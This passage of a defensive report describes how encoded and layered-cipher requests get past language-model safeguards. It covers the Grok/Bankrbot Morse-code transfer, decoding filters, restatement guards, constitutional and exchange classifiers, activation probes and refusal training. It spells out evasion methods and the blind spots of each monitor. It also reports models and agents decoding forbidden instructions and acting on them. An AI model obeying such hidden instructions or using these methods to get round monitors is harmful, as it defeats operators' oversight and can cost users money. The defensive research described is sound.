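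All these rates come from skill files that the researchers had shortened with GPT-6 Sol. With the original, longer files, the layered attack's success rate fell from 40% to 1.4% for Gemma 4 31B and from 36% to 8.6% for Muse Glimmer. Gemma tried to decrypt the text in only 4% of cases, compared with 81% with the shortened files. The planted lines were probably easier to overlook among the many other instructions, although shortening the files had also changed their wording. The researchers tested the longer files only with the four open models, so the rates for GPT-6 and Claude may overstate the risk from skills of ordinary length.

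### When one system decodes and another acts

In May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok without stealing its private key. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse code* (2026) reconstructs the attack from public posts because the original message had been deleted. The attacker posted a payment instruction in Morse code on X. Grok reportedly translated it and published a reply in plain English that tagged Bankrbot, a payment bot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and sent the attacker 3 billion tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000.

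A membership token had reportedly given the wallet wider transfer rights. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker had reportedly sent the token to the wallet beforehand, whereas CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker found it there. Bankr's developer later said 80% of the funds had been returned.

Grok decoded the Morse code message, and Bankrbot carried out the instruction. Translating Morse code is harmless, so Grok had little reason to refuse. Bankrbot received plain English, so a better decoder in front of it would have made no difference. It needed to check whether a public reply from Grok should be able to authorize spending. An earlier version had ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but the developers left that rule out when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger block.

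### Checks that remain

An operator can check what a tool returns before the model reads it. If the sandbox prints the decrypted instruction, a filter at this point can read it without having the key or being able to decode. Adversa reports that it repeated the Grok attack on a coding agent guarded by a product it sells, and that the product stopped the attack when the plain text appeared. Adversa gives no rates for missed attacks or false alarms.

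A filter for harmful words would still miss "water the plants" or an instruction to back up a file, so it also needs a record of where the text came from. Software around the model can label a string as coming from a web page and keep that label after decryption, so that the decrypted text has no more authority than the page. This is harder if the plain text never appears in one piece. Utevsky told The Register that an attacker could split an instruction across several encrypted fragments, pages or tool outputs, though Adversa has not demonstrated this.

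Checks on actions don't depend on reading the hidden text. Adversa recommends asking the user before an agent contacts a new address or makes a change it can't undo, and refusing such actions when nobody is there to ask. The approval request should show the actual values, not a template with blanks. A Grok user would then have seen their own conversation in the web address before Grok sent it. However, frequent requests slow the agent down, and users may start approving them without reading them.

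An operator can also look for a suspicious sequence, such as an agent reading an outside page, running code and then contacting an unfamiliar server. In a chatbot, this may be rare enough to investigate every time. Coding agents routinely run code and contact servers, so the same rule could produce mostly false alarms. Adversa advises reviewing any encrypted string that comes with decryption directions, but never blocking it automatically.

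Limits on permissions apply even when every other check has missed the attack. Adversa suggests having a model without tools or passwords read untrusted pages and pass on only structured data, such as a date or a price. For wallets, CryptoSlate recommends spending limits and a list of approved recipients, enforced by ordinary code outside the model. Either could have stopped or reduced the Bankrbot transfer, however the attacker had encoded the order. Similarly, Gemini's code tool had no outside web access, which prevented the data theft without detecting anything. This restriction could not prevent the jailbreak, because the harm there was in the answer itself.

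## Defences before, during and after decoding

An operator can check for a hidden request before the model decodes it, during decoding, or after the model starts to answer. Developers can also train the model to refuse a request it has decoded. Each defence misses some encoded requests, and adding a second helps only if it catches some of those the first misses.

### Decoding the prompt before filtering it

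The defence that takes the least compute is an ordinary program that undoes common encodings before the filter runs. It looks for stretches of text that seem encoded, tries its decoders on them, and keeps every output produced without an error. It repeats this on the results, up to a fixed number of rounds. The filter then checks the original prompt and all the decoded versions.

Suppose a user asks the chatbot that can't discuss plants to decode and answer am5ncmUgZ3VyIGN5bmFnZg==. The string has 24 characters, a multiple of four, and ends in two equals signs, so the program tries Base64 and gets "jngre gur cynagf". In the second round it tries all 25 letter shifts on that result, and a shift of 13 gives "water the plants". A third round finds nothing more to decode, and the filter then finds "plants" and blocks the prompt. A program that discarded every non-English result would have stopped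 after the first round.

With 28 decoders (Base64, hexadecimal, reversal and 25 shifts), three rounds could produce 28 + 28² + 28³ = 22,764 versions. The real number is far lower, because Base64 and hexadecimal decoders fail on most text and two shifts in a row are the same as one. The limit on rounds keeps the delay short, but it also lets a user get past the program by adding more layers than the limit allows. Few people have an honest reason to encode a sentence six times, so the operator can flag any prompt that is still decoding when the program reaches the limit.

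Short strings cause false alarms. Shifting every letter of "cheer" forward seven places gives "jolly", so if the program tried every shift on single words, a chatbot that bans "jolly" would block ordinary prompts containing "cheer". Shifting a whole sentence hardly ever produces another readable one, so the program can avoid most of these errors by ignoring very short results. Because the filter checks the decoded text, it disrupts developers who paste in Base64 while debugging much less than a ban on encoded text would.

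The program misses anything it has no decoder for, such as a riddle, a private vocabulary, or a scrambled alphabet that the prompt explains in English. Decoding these means following the prompt's instructions, which usually takes a language model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters be able to decode Base64 and ROT13 and read text in images, but advises against relying on filters alone because disguised text often gets past them.

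*Blind, Not Weak* tested a defence in which a language model does the decoding. The attacks included six ways of putting a request in an image, which a text-only filter can't read. The chatbot's own model first transcribes any text in the image, then restates the whole request in one or two plain sentences without answering it. A guard checks the restatement, and if it approves, the model answers the original prompt.

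Restating the transcription before checking it weakened the defence against one attack, which splits a request into pieces and scatters them across a grid of unrelated text. The attack succeeded on 5% of 100 requests when the guard WildGuard checked the transcription itself, and on 26% when the model restated the transcription first.

A short restatement drops details, and in this attack the forbidden request is one of them. For example, a picture might contain twelve notes, three of which together ask how to water plants, while the others are about football and train times. A transcription would include all twelve, but a two-sentence restatement might mention only general questions about hobbies and travel, so the guard would never receive the word "plants". The model then answers the original picture and can still combine the three notes.

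Across all six image attacks, the transcriptions kept about 80% of the original request's main words and the restatements about 40%. WildGuard blocked 92% of the harmful transcriptions and about 69% of the harmful restatements.

Requests hidden in computer code can be lost in the same way when the model restates them. The model tends to describe what the program does, and in one case it reduced the hidden request to "a main task". Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests in their original code but only 21% after the model restated them. However, it also blocked 61% of harmless requests in the same kind of code, compared with 10% in plain text, so it was probably reacting to the code itself.

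An operator can avoid losing this information by having the guard check both the restatement and the original text. The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of doing this with one small model, Qwen2.5-VL. An attack on a request counts as successful if any of eleven disguises worked. The harmless requests come from a set designed to look risky. All figures are percentages.

| Guard | Attack success: guard alone | With restatement | With both texts | Harmless refused: guard alone | With restatement | With both texts |
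|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 | 68 | 43 | 48 | 62 | 83 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 68 | 50 | 49 | 62 | 83 |
| GuardReasoner | 84 | 71 | 63 | 65 | 59 | 85 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 78 | 49 | 29 | 33 | 36 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 | 81 | 58 | 44 | 47 | 62 |

Without any guard, attackers succeeded on 89% of the requests and the model refused 26% of the harmless ones. Checking both texts lowered attack success with every guard, but four of the five then refused most of the harmless requests. Ordinary traffic would contain far fewer borderline requests, so a real service should refuse a much smaller share of harmless ones. Transcribing and restating roughly doubled the waiting time.

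The attack success rates are high partly because the attacker can choose the best of eleven disguises for each request. The average rate for a single disguise would be about a quarter as high, but it would understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

The model restated none of the Base64 requests correctly, although a short program can decode Base64 perfectly. An operator would do better to use a program for standard encodings and a language model for the rest. Base64 was also nearly useless as an attack on this model because the model could not read it, so the results don't show how well the defence would protect a model that can read it.

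### Checking the answer

An output filter doesn't have to decode the request, because the model has already done so. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one for prompts and one for answers. Both are based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid. A model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each kind, and other software translates, rewords and disguises them. The researchers then train both filters on the results.

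After each token, the output filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the filter stops the answer. This lets the service show answers as the model writes them, but a user may receive the beginning of a harmful answer before the estimate passes the threshold.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. The ten questions all related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks, nobody submitted a method that got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Some participants tried encodings, but the most successful mainly reworded questions to sound harmless or drew out very long answers that scored well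 with the automated grader.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical. An improved version focused on chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and required 23.7% more computation. It cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5% on kinds of jailbreak absent from the filters' training.

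Sharma and colleagues built these test jailbreaks partly from ciphers, and removed any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without refusal training. Otherwise, a cipher that the model can't read would count as a success for the filters. But the 5% covers every kind of jailbreak in the test, so the rate for ciphers alone could be higher or lower.

Encoded answers are a problem for a filter that reads only outputs. The filter can in principle decode a Base64 answer, because everything it needs is in the answer. A private vocabulary is harder to decode because its definitions are in the prompt. If the prompt tells the model to write "paint" for "water" and "chairs" for "plants", the model might answer, "Paint the chairs twice a week, but less in winter." Nothing in that answer reveals that it is about plants. Sharma and colleagues had trained their input filter to block prompts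 that set up such codes, so the output filter depended on the input filter to keep answers readable.

Attackers found ways around that arrangement, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the response together with the prompt that defines "paint" and "chairs". The first version needed 50% more compute than the pair. The researchers then built two systems that use less compute, in which a small first stage checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

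A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing, because the second stage makes the final decision. The first stage can therefore be quite sensitive. The final system sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and blocked 0.05%.

The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as serious if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

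| System | Cost relative to the pair | Attempts | Serious attacks | Serious attacks per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

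Cost clearly fell, but the improvement in security is less certain than it looks in the table. At the rate for separate filters, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious attacks on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger for the three exchange systems combined, which had eight serious attacks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate for separate filters. The protected models, some of the questions and the rewards also changed between tests.

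The counts also leave out universal jailbreaks that experts outside the paid programme found for the system with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that most ciphers fail against Anthropic's deployed classifier, but that a few complex ones often get through, as does text that attackers find by automated search.

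### Reading the model's activity

At each token t, a probe takes the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, h, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score(t) = w · h(t) + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training on exchanges that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. The model has already computed h, so the probe adds almost no computation or delay. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

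Probes suit encoded requests because a model must work out what a request means before it can answer properly. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) tested this with a model that reasoned in encoded text. The questions required an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. A probe for "Sally Ride" responded most strongly where the encoded text was about her, especially in the middle layers, where the model represented encoded text much like ordinary text.

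A word like "anthrax" can score high even in a history lesson, so Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens. If one token scores 10 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.25, which counts as harmless. They also adjust the training so that the probe can give a low score to the harmless beginning of an exchange that later becomes harmful. This should help with ciphers too, because the first part of a reply may contain only decoding steps.

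*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes a stricter version of the probe that averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so one alarming phrase is less likely to trigger it. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, it caught about a third more of the harmful ones than the earlier design. It still raised false alarms in long expert conversations full of technical terms.

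The probe did little better than guessing on the five ciphers mentioned earlier until the researchers trained the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read them. After that training, the probe scored a random harmful exchange above a random harmless one up to 98.85% of the time, close to its 99.90% on plain text.

If this holds more widely, a probe has an advantage over an outside filter, because the probe fails mainly on text that the model can't read either. But these ciphers had only one layer, and Llama had learnt them through extra training. A model that follows instructions in the prompt to decode several layers might represent the request differently.

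*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* seems to contradict this result, since its probe did poorly on ciphers until its training data included some. That probe used only the last token of a text, at a single layer of the model. The *Segment-Level Coherence* probe combined all layers and many tokens, which may be why it didn't need cipher examples in training.

The same study compared its probe with other defences. OpenAI's moderation service caught at most 0.2% of the requests in any cipher. A Claude model told to look for codes and reject them caught every request in the letter and number ciphers, but only 81% of those hidden in the last words of lines of verse and 46% of those hidden in the first words. The probe caught at least 99% of both kinds of verse. Claude may have recognised the obvious ciphers by their appearance, which would explain why it did worse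 when the code looked like a poem.

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares them with a more expensive method, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash reads and judges each prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each method got wrong.

| Type of prompt | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
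|---|---|---|
| Harmful, short | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Harmful, inside a very long text | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Harmful, spread over several messages | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Harmful, with a known jailbreak | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Harmful, rewritten as a story | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Harmless, about computer security | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless, ordinary | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks inside very long prompts, because a few harmful sentences barely changed the average. The probe in the table uses the highest-scoring short passage instead. Layered ciphers could cause the same problem, since a model may write pages of decoding steps around one harmful sentence.

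The Gemini probes also read only the prompt. If the model decodes a stack of ciphers in its reasoning, the request's meaning may not be detectable until after the prompt ends. A probe meant to catch such requests has to keep running while the model writes.

A low score doesn't prove that a model has failed to decode a text. Zhang and colleagues point out that a linear probe finds information only if the model represents it in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. An attacker might also look for wording that keeps the score low. Neither of the two cipher studies tested attackers who adapt to the probe, and Kramár and colleagues say their own methods did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

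### Training the model to judge what it has decoded

Refusal training needs no extra decoder, because the model checks the same text it would answer. But the earlier tests of stacked ciphers showed that a model can decode a forbidden request and then answer it.

In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to consider safety rules before answering. To create training examples, they put the company's rules in a model's prompt and had it reason about them before it answered each request. Another model selected the best examples. They then trained on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model had to recall them. In a further stage, a judging model that had the rules rewarded answers that followed them.

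In one example, a user sends OpenAI's o1 an encoded request for payment methods that the police can't trace. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, identifies it as an attempt at trickery, works through the relevant rule and refuses. The attack succeeded at bypass and reconstruction but failed at execution.

One example can't show how often this happens. OpenAI also used deliberative alignment for o4-mini, which Nguyen and colleagues later tested with SEAL. The model could usually read requests in a single cipher, and it refused most of them. In the main test, which used random stacks of ciphers, it answered most requests. Reasoning about the rules evidently did not work reliably on layered requests, although SEAL's fictional story and repeated attempts may explain part of the failure.

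Sharma and colleagues measured how much ordinary safety training reduced attack success on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without this training and 14% on one with it. The first figure is low because participants had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the filters, so even a model that complied gave them little useful information. The test also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which predates Anthropic's reasoning models, so newer training could do better.

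Reasoning about rules takes extra time, though a model that already reasons before it answers may need to write only a few more sentences. The larger risk is that a model refuses disguised text, harmful or not, as Llama 3.1 did with look-alike letters.

Training also protects models that people run on their own computers, where they can leave out the filters. But this protection is easy to undo, since further training on a small amount of data can remove a model's refusals.

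### When miss rates multiply

Suppose one filter misses 10% of harmful requests and so does another. An operator who runs both might expect only 1% to get through, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss 1% only if they fail independently. Suppose that 90 of 100 harmful requests are in Base64 and 10 use a private vocabulary, and that both filters can decode Base64 but not the vocabulary. Each filter misses the same 10 requests, so the second catches nothing that the first missed. Attackers who notice this will send every request in the private vocabulary, and both filters will miss them all.

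Most cases lie between these extremes. For two filters with miss rates m₁ and m₂, and a correlation r between their misses,

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two defences each miss 10% of attacks, both miss the same attack 1% of the time when their misses are uncorrelated, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. Even a moderate correlation therefore removes much of the expected benefit of combining them.

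Filters that work in different ways are less likely to share a blind spot. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe paired with a separate classifier to a pair of separate classifiers. The probe's and classifier's scores agreed less with each other than the two classifiers' scores did, and that pair stopped more attacks and used less compute.

In a similar example, *Blind, Not Weak* combined WildGuard and its own decoding system with SemanticSmooth, a defence that rewords a prompt several times and returns an answer typical of the majority. SemanticSmooth nearly always stopped requests hidden in code, which the decoding system handled badly, but it did worse than the decoding system on most of the other attacks. Attackers succeeded on 81% of requests against SemanticSmooth alone, 43% against the decoding system alone and 30% against the combination. If the two defences failed independently,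 attackers would succeed on about 35%, but with only 100 requests the difference between 30% and 35% could be chance. The combination still refused 84% of the harmless test requests.

On Sharma and colleagues' sample of red-teaming prompts, the input filter reduced the attack success rate from 14% to 2%, and adding the output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The output filter therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had passed the input filter. Operators need this conditional rate rather than the product of miss rates from separate tests, because requests that get past one filter may be unusually hard for the next to catch.

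False alarms increase as filters are added. If two filters each independently block 5% of harmless requests, together they block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and four would block 18.5%. An operator can avoid this by blocking a request only when two filters agree, as in a staged system, but then an attacker has to fool only one. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 3% of those it receives, about 4.9% get through. With the same miss rates, two independent filters that could each block a request alone would let through only 0.06%.

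Some of these defences also share weaknesses. A probe and refusal training both depend on how the model represents the decoded request, so a disguise that makes the model represent the request as harmless could defeat both. A decoding program doesn't have that weakness, but it fails on codes it wasn't built to handle. An operator can find shared weaknesses by running every defence on the same prompts, recording which prompts each one misses, and repeating the test after attackers have had time to adapt.

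Bugs in the surrounding software can let an attack through however good the filters are. In Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming programme, the output filter flagged one participant's harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after each flag, so the participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.
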